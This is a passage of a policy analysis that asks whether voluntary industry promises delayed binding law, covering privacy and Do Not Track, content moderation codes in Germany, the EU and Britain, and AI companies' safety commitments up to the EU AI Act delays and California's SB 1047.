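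The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, understood its pledge more narrowly. The day after the announcement, one of its board members, Zaneis (2012), wrote to the working group that the alliance would add a browser tool to its existing opt-out program but had not agreed to any W3C standard that differed from its own principles. According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Digital Advertising Alliance Supports Browser-Based Choice Mechanism* (2012), the alliance's lawyer had called the name Do Not Track a misnomer because the mechanism would stop only some data collection.

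The government and the industry had therefore announced an agreement that they understood differently. The ambiguity helped the alliance, which got public praise from the White House for a promise it could keep without accepting the consortium's standard. But Zaneis openly explained the promise's limits within a day, which a company trying to mislead the working group would be unlikely to do.

No binding rule was close to being adopted. Members of Congress introduced do-not-track bills in 2011, but none reached a vote. The White House wanted a privacy law, and Next TV's *Industry Commits to Enforceable Browser-Based Do Not Track* reported that it planned to press companies to adopt its principles voluntarily in the meantime. California passed a law in 2013, but it only required sites to disclose how they responded to do-not-track signals, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored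 them.

### Why the working group failed

The participants never agreed on what companies should stop doing. Privacy advocates objected to the collection of browsing data itself. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting the data for several purposes, even if they stopped using it to choose advertisements. At a workshop before the group formed, attendees hummed to show which definition of tracking they preferred, and the hums were split fairly evenly.

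Some of the disagreement was about facts. Yahoo's Shane Wiley argued that a company could separate browsing records from real people by scrambling the identifying numbers. Computer scientists Edward Felten of Princeton and Jonathan Mayer of Stanford replied that someone could often still work out whose records they were. The W3C had no procedure for settling such a question.

Participants had assumed that the signal would stay off until a user turned it on, which few people would do. But in 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send it by default. Internet Explorer had more than half of the desktop market, so advertisers that had been prepared to lose data on a small minority of users now faced losing it on about half. In October the alliance announced that it would not require companies to honor signals that a browser maker had switched on. The nine months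 ended in November without a working system.

The participants Tene and Hughes interviewed, from both sides, all described Microsoft's decision as a disaster for the talks, but they disagreed about the rest. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, argued that companies benefited most if the talks produced no result, because they could keep tracking people while the talks continued. Mayer said it was trivially easy to reopen an issue that the group had discussed for years, and thought advertising groups had filled the working group with their own people to make any unwelcome decision very hard to reach. Joining cost a large company more than $68,000, and several trade associations took part alongside their own members.

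Some industry participants said they had worried less about privacy advocates than about rivals using the standard to gain an advantage. Microsoft's decision makes that believable. One participant thought the company had acted to hurt Google, which depended far more on advertising.

By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls and eight in-person meetings, but its leading participants had already left. In July 2013 it rejected a proposal from the alliance. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explained that the proposal would have restricted whether and how long companies kept the addresses of pages people visited, while letting them record general interests such as travel. Mayer resigned that month, writing "This is not process: this is the absence of process", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Digital Advertising Alliance Leaves the Do Not Track Working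 Group*. Peter Swire, the co-chair who had tried to force a decision, left in August for a presidential review panel.

The alliance withdrew in September. Its director, Mastria (2013), cited "more than two years of good-faith effort" and no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution. The alliance accused Swire of abandoning the consortium's normal procedure. Swire replied that this was only "the most convenient excuse", in an exchange that Jaffe (2013) forwarded.

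The withdrawal is some evidence that the alliance was not negotiating only for delay, at least by 2013. It also suggests that the alliance no longer expected a law to follow if the talks broke down. Associations Now (2014) reported that in June 2014 the alliance asked the W3C to stop the work altogether, saying that the effort had "outlived any utility it may have had". The remaining participants published a technical definition of tracking and closed the group in January 2019, because too few browsers and companies were using the standard as written.

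Tene and Hughes concluded that participants lost nothing by stalling because no regulation backed the talks. Mayer noticed that both sides made concessions only when events outside the talks threatened them. Advocates compromised when Microsoft's decision endangered the negotiations, and advertisers hinted at concessions when browser makers seemed ready to block tracking themselves.

### The facial recognition talks

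The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, ran the third set of talks. An earlier round on mobile apps had ended in 2013 with a code for short privacy notices, which Tene and Hughes considered a modest result. In February 2014 the agency invited companies and consumer groups to write a voluntary code for commercial facial recognition. The agency could not impose a code, and no binding rule would follow if the talks failed.

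Nine consumer and privacy groups walked out of the talks on facial recognition in June 2015, after 16 months. They had asked companies to agree that a business should get permission before using the technology to identify a stranger by name on a public street. The groups said that no company or trade association in the talks would agree. Industry participants answered that a single consent rule could not suit uses as different as tagging photographs and watching for shoplifters. They continued without the groups and in June 2016 published recommendations that encouraged companies to disclose their practices but did not require consent.

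Technical difficulty explains less here than it did with Do Not Track. Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get written consent before collecting face scans, and Texas had a similar law. Facebook users in Illinois sued the company under the Illinois law in 2015, and it eventually settled for $650 million. The companies in the talks therefore knew that a legislature could write a consent rule, and they had good financial reasons to keep one out of a national code.

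These talks probably did not delay a federal law. The White House published a draft privacy bill in February 2015, but it attracted little support in Congress, and no serious bill on facial recognition was pending.

### Would Congress have acted sooner?

The collapse of the talks did not make a federal law easier to pass, which suggests that they were not the main obstacle. By the end of 2025, 12 years after the advertising alliance walked out, Congress still had not passed a general privacy law. The most successful bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Members disagreed over whether it should override state privacy laws and whether people could sue companies that broke it, and voluntary programs had little to do with either dispute.

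So the talks probably delayed Congress little after 2011. The case that talks caused delay is stronger for 1998, because the FTC had a model law ready and held it back in response to promises. Even then, the documented delay is only in when the FTC asked Congress for a law, and nobody can say with confidence that Congress would have passed one.

Repeated talks may have had a cumulative effect, with each new program giving legislators another reason to put off privacy legislation. But that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of ordinary lobbying, which would have continued without any talks.

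### California's deadline

In 2018 companies in California faced a deadline they could not extend. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had spent about $3 million on a privacy measure and collected more than 600,000 signatures to put it to voters in November. State law let sponsors withdraw a measure until 28 June. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his if the legislature passed an acceptable law first.

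Legislators published the text of the California Consumer Privacy Act on 21 June. Both houses passed it without a dissenting vote on 28 June, the governor signed it the same day, and Mactaggart withdrew his ballot measure. The act gave people the right to learn what data a company held on them, have it deleted and stop its sale.

Large technology and telecommunications companies had funded opposition to the ballot measure but objected less to the bill. The measure would have let people sue over more kinds of violations and would have required a 70% majority in the legislature to amend it. The bill limited private lawsuits to certain data breaches, and an ordinary majority could change it later. Without a deal, companies risked a stricter law that would be very hard to undo, so delay had become worse for them than agreement.

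An earlier version of the same bill, which covered only internet providers, had stalled in the state senate in September 2017. The comparison is imperfect because public anger at Facebook grew after newspapers revealed in March 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The scandal may explain why legislators wanted a law that year, but the withdrawal date is the obvious reason they finished it in a week.

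The law's quick passage left drafting errors that legislators had to correct, and the law did not take effect until January 2020, which gave companies 18 months to lobby for amendments. In November 2020, voters approved a second measure from Mactaggart that strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it.

### An opt-out signal with a law behind it

California also revived the idea behind Do Not Track. Regulations that took effect in August 2020 required companies that sell personal data to treat a browser signal as a valid request to stop. Two months later, a group of researchers, browser makers and publishers launched the Global Privacy Control. It works almost the same way as Do Not Track, by adding a line with a 1 to the browser's requests, but companies covered by the law can no longer ignore the signal.

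The first public penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. California's attorney general had accused it of selling customers' data without telling them and of ignoring the signal. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Tractor Supply, a farm and garden retailer, $1.35 million for violations that included failing to honor such signals. The same month, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of companies that appeared to ignore the signals.

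About a dozen states had similar requirements by the start of 2026. Most people still have to install an extension or choose a particular browser to send the signal, but a California law passed in 2025 will require every browser to offer a setting for it from 1 January 2027.

California's law defined the sale and sharing of personal data, and regulators applied the signal to both, without settling the argument about tracking that had divided the working group. In Sephora's case, the attorney general said the company was selling data when it let other companies collect data on its customers in exchange for advertising and analytics services. A website can still collect data on its own visitors for its own use, which the advertising industry had insisted on in 2012. The rule is narrower than many privacy advocates wanted, but California could adopt it without the advertisers' consent.

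## Did talks postpone law? Content moderation in Europe

Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom all sought voluntary promises from social media companies before passing laws on harmful posts. In Germany, companies had legal duties about two years after making their promise. In the EU and the UK, this took between five and seven and a half years. All three eventually legislated, which the US Congress never did on online privacy, so comparing them helps to show what makes talks shorter or longer.

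### Germany's two tests

Inciting hatred, denying the Holocaust and displaying Nazi symbols were already crimes in Germany, and websites had to remove illegal posts they knew about, but many stayed up. In September 2015, after a rise in racist posts, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, set up a task force with internet companies and civil society groups. That December, Facebook, Google and Twitter promised to review most reported posts within 24 hours and delete the illegal ones. According to AFP's *Germany says internet giants to crack down on hate speech* (2015), they agreed to apply German law, not just their own terms of use, and Maas announced that monitoring would follow. The Associated Press's *Germany* (2015) described a looser promise to remove posts within a day "if possible".

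Two ministries, including Maas's own, paid jugendschutz.net, a youth protection organization, to test the promise. Its staff searched by hand for criminal posts and found 622 for a test in July and August 2016 and 540 for another in January and February 2017. They first reported each post from an ordinary account with no visible link to the organization. A week later they reported whatever remained through an accredited account, which only YouTube and Twitter offered. Finally, they emailed a contact at the company.

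| Share of criminal posts removed or blocked in Germany | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an ordinary user's report, summer 2016 | 46% | 10% | 1% |
| After an ordinary user's report, early 2017 | 39% | 90% | 1% |
| Within 24 hours of that report, early 2017 | 33% | 82% | 0% |
| After all steps, summer 2016 | 91% | 98% | 82% |
| After all steps, early 2017 | 93% | 100% | 100% |

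No company kept the promise in the first test, according to jugendschutz.net's *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2016). Only YouTube kept it in the second, according to the 2017 report of the same title.

YouTube's improvement makes it hard to argue that the target was impractical. Most of YouTube's test posts were videos, while most of Facebook's were comments, which may be harder to judge, but YouTube also removed a larger share of criminal comments, 43 of 51 (84%) compared with Facebook's 42 of 119 (35%). Facebook's apparent decline between the tests is less certain, because a seven-point change in samples of about 200 posts could be due to chance.

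The companies could answer that they removed nearly everything once a recognized organization contacted them. It makes sense to prioritize experts' reports, which are more reliable than those from ordinary users. But the companies had not limited their promise to experts' reports, and few users have a contact at Facebook.

### From a test to a law

In November 2016, Associated Press' *Germany* (2016) reported that Maas would continue the checks until March. If removal rates stayed so low, he said, "then we'll take legislative measures". He kept to that timetable, and a March 2017 draft law, *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* (2017), already cited the second test. The governing parties introduced their bill on 16 May, and parliament passed it on 30 June.

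The Network Enforcement Act required social networks with at least two million users in Germany to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal posts generally within seven days. A company that failed to run a proper complaints system risked a fine of up to €50 million. The act made much of the voluntary promise binding. According to the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), the promise had brought some improvement but not enough.

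The law had other causes besides the test results. The bill also mentioned false news during the 2016 US election, and HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes a heated debate about fake news and hate speech that pushed politicians toward legislation. Germany was due to elect a new parliament in September 2017, and unfinished bills lapse at an election, so the governing parties had to pass the law before then. The tests gave them evidence and a date, but the election deadline probably helped them finish so quickly.

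The talks could have delayed the law by at most 18 months, the time between the promise and the vote. The delay was probably shorter, since the ministry does not appear to have had a bill ready in 2015. Measurement also made the government less dependent on the companies, because the ministry could find out what happened to reported posts without access to the teams reviewing them. Facebook had a contractor set up such teams in early 2016, but a Bundestag paper records Maas's complaint that his officials had not been allowed to visit them.

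### Fast removal is not accurate removal

The German tests could not detect wrongful deletions because the testers looked only at posts that they considered illegal or harmful to minors. Suppose users report 1,000 posts, of which 300 are illegal. A company that deletes all 1,000 scores 100% on such a test despite removing 700 lawful posts, while a company that deletes 270 illegal posts and 30 lawful ones scores 90%. Testers could have detected wrongful deletions by also reporting some lawful posts.

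The law created a similar incentive, since companies could be fined for leaving illegal posts up but not for deleting lawful ones. In June 2017 a coalition that included the industry association Bitkom (2017) warned of such *overblocking*. The industry had commercial reasons to oppose the bill, but the coalition could also cite a Münster University report prepared for the media freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The report welcomed the bill's general approach but found numerous problems in it.

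Later evidence on overblocking is mixed. Bundestag (2021), a government reply from April of that year, summarizes a study by the media law professor Marc Liesching, who found signs of overblocking but also indications that the law had no direct, significant effect. These findings could both be true if companies were deleting lawful posts under their own rules. Humanistische Union's *Zahlen zur Anwendungspraxis des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* found that, in nearly every category, companies deleted far more posts for breaking those rules than for breaking the law. If companies had tightened their rules to avoid fines, the law's influence would not appear in the count of posts deleted as illegal.

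In the same figures, average deletion rates ranged from 24% of complaints at Facebook to 50% at Google. These rates can't be compared with the test results, because users also complain about lawful posts. To learn whether a company decided correctly, someone would have to review a sample of the posts.

The bill's drafters expected the law to cost the networks €28 million a year. Germany's justice office fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for publishing incomplete figures on complaints, not for leaving posts online. Parliament gave users a general right to have a deletion reviewed only in 2021. Legislating in six weeks can end a delay, but it may also leave out safeguards that longer bargaining would have produced.

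Voluntary codes can endanger free expression too. In *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*, Bukovská (2019) examined this risk in the EU's code, under which companies also judged what was illegal.

### An EU code that met its target

The European Commission agreed that code with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube on 31 May 2016. Its main target, similar to the German one, was for companies to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts where necessary. Organizations across the EU tested this by reporting posts they considered illegal. The table combines results from the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019), its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) and a news report by DW.

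| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The code may not have caused all of the large early improvement. The share of reports reviewed within a day rose most between the second and third rounds, when Germany passed its law and companies prepared to comply with it.

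In 2019 the Commission called the average removal rate satisfactory, noting that hate speech is not always easy to distinguish from protected speech. In 2022, Facebook disagreed with the testers about what counted as hate speech in 15.5% of the cases reported to it, and YouTube in 3%. Facebook told the Commission that it had restored 130,000 posts on appeal in the first three months of 2019. That is about 3% of the 4 million it removed for hate speech in that period, and the true error rate may be higher because many users never appeal.

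The average share of reports reviewed within a day fell by 26 percentage points between 2020 and 2022, yet every company still met the target because the code required them to review only a majority in that time. Twitter removed 45% of reported posts in spring 2022, months before Elon Musk bought the company, while YouTube removed 90%.

The decline began around the time the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), a binding law for online platforms, in December 2020. By then, good results could no longer prevent a law, so companies had less reason to exceed the target. This may explain the decline, but the pandemic also disrupted the work of human reviewers, and the reported posts differed from round to round.

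The code lasted more than seven years before the DSA's duties applied to the largest platforms in August 2023. Not all of that time can fairly count as delay. After the poor first results, the Commission warned the companies in December 2016 that it might legislate if they did not act faster, and raised the possibility again in September 2017. But the results had begun to improve by then, and the companies met the target for most of the period. The DSA also covers much more than hate speech and needed the agreement of the European Parliament and a majority of member states.

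### Promises about disinformation

The EU had more trouble setting a target for disinformation, most of which is legal. A government that respects free speech can't simply demand that companies delete false statements. The 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation instead dealt with matters such as advertising revenue, fake accounts and access for researchers. *Facebook, Google, Twitter urged by EU to do more against fake news* (Foo, 2020) reported that the companies had signed the code to stave off heavier regulation.

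After the code's first year, the Commission could not say precisely how well it had worked. In its September 2020 assessment, the Commission praised the code as a valuable framework for dialogue but blamed its shortcomings mainly on self-regulation, according to the Commission's summary. Telecompaper's *EU says self-regulation not enough to combat fake news online* reported that the quality of the companies' information was still insufficient. Věra Jourová, the Commission vice president responsible, said "the time has come to go beyond self-regulatory measures". The Commission proposed the DSA three months later.

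The code continued alongside the new law. In June 2022, 34 organizations signed a stronger version with detailed performance indicators. They had written this version so that it could later count under the DSA. Twitter, by then owned by Musk, submitted an incomplete report in early 2023, the only major platform to do so, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023). Twitter left the code that May. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, responded that "obligations remain", according to DW's *EU* (2023).

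Breton could say this because the DSA would apply to Twitter three months later. If the company had left the code in 2019, the main consequence would have been bad publicity.

### What happened when promises became auditable

The Commission and a board of national regulators accepted the hate speech code under the DSA on 20 January 2025 and the disinformation code on 13 February. The disinformation code's new status took effect on 1 July. Joining either code remains voluntary, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) notes that any signatory may leave the disinformation code. But independent auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms keep their commitments under the codes. The Commission can also use the codes as a benchmark for judging whether platforms meet their legal duty to reduce risks. General-purpose AI has a similar arrangement.

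Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok reduced their promises before the disinformation code changed status. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the lists of measures they submitted in 2022 and 2025. The average number of measures per service fell from 77 to 53 out of 132, a drop of 31%. The number of measures that support fact-checkers fell by 64%. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, went from 99 measures to 47, while Facebook went from 112 to 96.

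The critics can reasonably read this as evidence that some of the earlier promises committed companies to little. LinkedIn withdrew from fact-checking on the grounds that the measures were out of proportion to its risks, although its own risk assessment had rated election misinformation as a high risk. But a company that expects an audit also has an honest reason to drop vague promises, and LinkedIn said that terms such as "critical thinking" were hard to audit. Politics had changed too. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking program in the United States. Meta kept most of its European fact-checking commitments but reserved the right to reconsider them.

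The first test under the revised hate speech code took place in November and December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that platforms together reviewed 57.7% of 3,356 notices within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the posts. The review rate met the target of at least half given in the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), but fell short of the target of at least two-thirds that Euronews (2025) reported when the companies signed the code.

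The average also hid large differences between platforms. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), from a network of organizations that took part in the test, found that YouTube removed 27% of posts reported by ordinary users, while TikTok removed 62%. It estimated that YouTube reviewed 20% of reports within 24 hours, but INACH inferred review times from the replies it received, and YouTube rarely replied. Most platforms also disputed many of the cases or said that testers had used the wrong reporting channel. The Commission warns against comparing these results with those of earlier rounds because the method changed.

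Users can now appeal individual moderation decisions to independent bodies, and the results provide some of the evidence on accuracy that the early tests lacked. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). People choose which decisions to appeal, so this is not the platforms' overall error rate. Platforms don't have to follow the rulings.

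Binding rules ended the dependence on promises, but enforcement has been slow, and the Commission has rarely imposed penalties. It issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, when it ordered X (formerly Twitter) to pay €120 million over its misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and its barriers to researchers. That was more than two years after the duties began to apply to X, and the decision did not concern illegal posts or disinformation.

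### Britain's long route to a law

The United Kingdom took longer than Germany to legislate, but voluntary talks account for only a small part of the wait. In October 2017 the government's Internet Safety Strategy, a consultation paper, proposed a voluntary code of practice and an industry levy. In May 2018 the responsible minister, Matt Hancock, announced a law instead. He said only four of the 14 companies he had invited to talks had turned up, and that this had encouraged him to legislate.

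The rest of the delay had several causes:

| Period | What the UK was doing | Main reasons it took time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to May 2018 | Seeking voluntary action | Government preference for cooperation; poor response from companies |
| May 2018 to April 2019 | Writing a detailed policy paper | Preparation of a broad new regime while Brexit occupied the government |
| April 2019 to May 2021 | Consulting and drafting a bill | A new prime minister, an election and the pandemic |
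| May 2021 to March 2022 | Examining the draft in a parliamentary committee | Parliament's own scrutiny |
| March 2022 to October 2023 | Passing the bill | Two more changes of prime minister and a dispute over free speech |
| October 2023 to July 2025 | Writing and phasing in detailed rules | Consultations by the regulator, Ofcom |

The free speech dispute over the UK's Online Safety Bill concerned duties to deal with posts that were legal but harmful to adults. Several Conservative politicians argued that companies would respond by deleting lawful opinions. The government paused the bill in July 2022, during the contest to replace Boris Johnson as prime minister, and removed those duties in November. Platforms stood to benefit from that change, but the objection had support well beyond the industry.

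Companies fought parts of the bill. WhatsApp and Signal, for instance, said they would rather leave the country than weaken the encryption of private messages. In September 2023 the government said it would not require them to scan messages until this was technically feasible, but it kept the power in the bill. The dispute changed how the government planned to use the law but had little visible effect on when it passed. Private lobbying may have caused some delay, but no archive like the tobacco papers exists to show how much.

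The British government could also delay a rule on its own. A 2017 law required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, but officials repeatedly postponed the checks. In June 2019 the government admitted it had failed to notify the EU about part of the plan, and in October it abandoned the scheme.

The Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content finally applied from 17 March 2025, and those on protecting children, including new age checks, from 25 July. Companies can face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The law also has drawbacks. Adults now have to prove their age to see some lawful material, and some small forums closed or blocked British visitors because their operators did not want to take on its duties.

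### Why Germany moved sooner

In its talks with companies, Germany set a measured target and threatened a law, and two of the three companies missed the target. The EU's hate speech code also had regular measurements, and the Commission had warned that it might legislate, but the companies soon met their target. The disinformation code at first had no clear measure of success. Britain abandoned its voluntary approach within months but then took nearly seven years to put duties into force. So binding duties came soonest where a government had set a measured target, threatened a law and could show that companies had missed the target.

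Four cases are too few to prove that this combination was the cause. Germany also had an easier task, because its law dealt with posts that were already criminal, while Britain's created new duties covering a much wider range of harms. Germany's approaching election sped up its bill, while elections and leadership contests delayed Britain's.

The target was probably most useful for settling whether the companies had kept their word. After the second test, Facebook could dispute the choice of posts or the value of speed, but it could not credibly ask for another year to see whether the promise was working. The threat of a law was credible because Maas's coalition held about four-fifths of the seats in parliament. A regulator without such a majority could copy the test much more easily than it could make a credible threat.

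## AI companies' promises and the first binding AI laws

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 came with no test of whether the companies kept them. German officials, by contrast, could test whether social media companies kept their promise to review reported posts within a day. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House promises. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

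The signatories made eight commitments, including promises to *red-team* their models (attack them to find dangerous behavior) and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to protect *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. They split one commitment on social risks, for example, into four questions, including whether the company advanced privacy and whether it protected children. The researchers searched documents that each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two of them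 independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The first group's two-month head start is unlikely to explain that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some later signatories mostly don't develop their own models, so they had little to do to keep a promise to protect model weights.

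Companies scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-generated images and audio. Half of them made no models that generate images or audio and got most of these points automatically, but the other half still averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest, at 17%, on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 got nothing. They scored 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models.

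A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so a company could guard its weights well and say nothing about it. It might have a good reason, because a detailed description of its defenses could help an attacker. Still, at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

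The scores can also overstate companies' performance. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed, so the scores can't show how much they would have done without the promises.

The commitments did not prevent a binding rule in the short term. In October 2023, three months after the first signing, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted the order, which had made part of them compulsory.

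Some later failures were easy to see. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without the safety report it had promised the White House for such releases. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the company replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. Google published a short one about three weeks after the release. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before the accompanying report. These delays were short compared with those in tobacco regulation, but the reports are meant to inform people about a model's risks when they start using it.

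### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise, that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below it. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

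This promise was much easier to check than a promise to advance privacy because it set a date and called for a public document. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks or published one that month. The other 13 signatories still had to produce theirs.

The deadline was 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Meta was among the ten, although it had released a framework a week before the deadline.

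By November 2025, 20 companies had signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not kept the promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half in 2025. The timing suggests the deadline prompted some companies to act even without a penalty, though several were also preparing for duties under the EU's AI Act that began in August 2025.

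The frameworks left companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores reflect what companies wrote rather than what they did. But a framework that combined the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

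Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach, but they had promised to publish their reasons.

### Bargaining over general-purpose models in Brussels

Companies were contesting binding rules in Brussels while they made promises in Washington. In late 2022 the Council proposed extending some of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, leaving the hardest questions to the Commission. In March 2023 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators went further and proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of the Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most in any month of 2023 by Corporate Europe Observatory's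 count. By June the Parliament had chosen lighter duties written specifically for foundation models.

The companies mainly argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models. There is a reasonable case for this, because the same model can write birthday cards or screen job applicants. That approach would also have moved most compliance work from the few companies that develop models to the many that build products with them, even though the developers know the models best.

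Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for the most advanced models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply, and later withdrew the threat. Meta sent governments a 134-page document proposing its own wording for dozens of articles and parts of articles. The document looks more like hard bargaining than false negotiation because it gives officials text they can accept, though it also takes them time to read.

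During this bargaining over the Act's content, OpenAI also pushed to delay transparency requirements for general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI. The final Act kept duties for nearly all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for those that pose systemic risks.

### The code of practice and the calls for a pause

The Commission published the code of practice for these models on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties applied. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, so the EU has in effect attached the main promise from Seoul to a law.

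More than two dozen companies had signed the code by 1 August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta was still subject to the Act, just as Twitter still faced legal duties after leaving the EU's disinformation code.

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission said the next day that there would be no pause, but on 19 November it proposed one for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk rules were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force,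 amending the AI Act*.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement may benefit companies for longer than the 12 or 16 months in the table. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the cutoff date in the Act, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A later start gives companies more time to bring exempt systems to market.

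### Companies or late standards?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, as well as the late technical standards. The explanation is credible. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, but their task was difficult because the Commission had asked them to start 14 months before the Act's final text appeared.

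The companies' July 2025 request to pause both sets of rules helps to separate the effect of their pressure from the effect of missing standards. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which lacked most of their standards, but the rules for general-purpose models, which had a finished code, went ahead. If pressure from companies had been enough, lawmakers would probably have postponed both.

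The comparison is imperfect because the high-risk rules affect many more European manufacturers, whose governments vote in the Council. Lawmakers could also have responded to the missing standards differently, for instance with a shorter delay, and pressure from companies may have influenced their choice. But a postponement on this scale probably would not have happened if the standards had been ready on time.

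Companies could also have delayed the standards. A participant in European standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that consultants can join a committee without naming their clients, and that the editor of an AI standard may work for a large technology company. This would give companies a chance to slow the work. However, the participant complained that the standards would be too weak and did not accuse anyone of delaying them. Confidentiality rules also make it hard for outsiders to find out whether companies did.

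The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. That would have given anyone on a standards committee who wanted more time a reason to work slowly. Lawmakers removed that incentive by fixing the start at those dates, but this also ruled out an earlier start. If the standards are late again, companies can use the same argument to seek another postponement.

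### California's year between veto and law

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI failed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill aimed to prevent critical harms such as major cyberattacks and would have made developers liable in some cases (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

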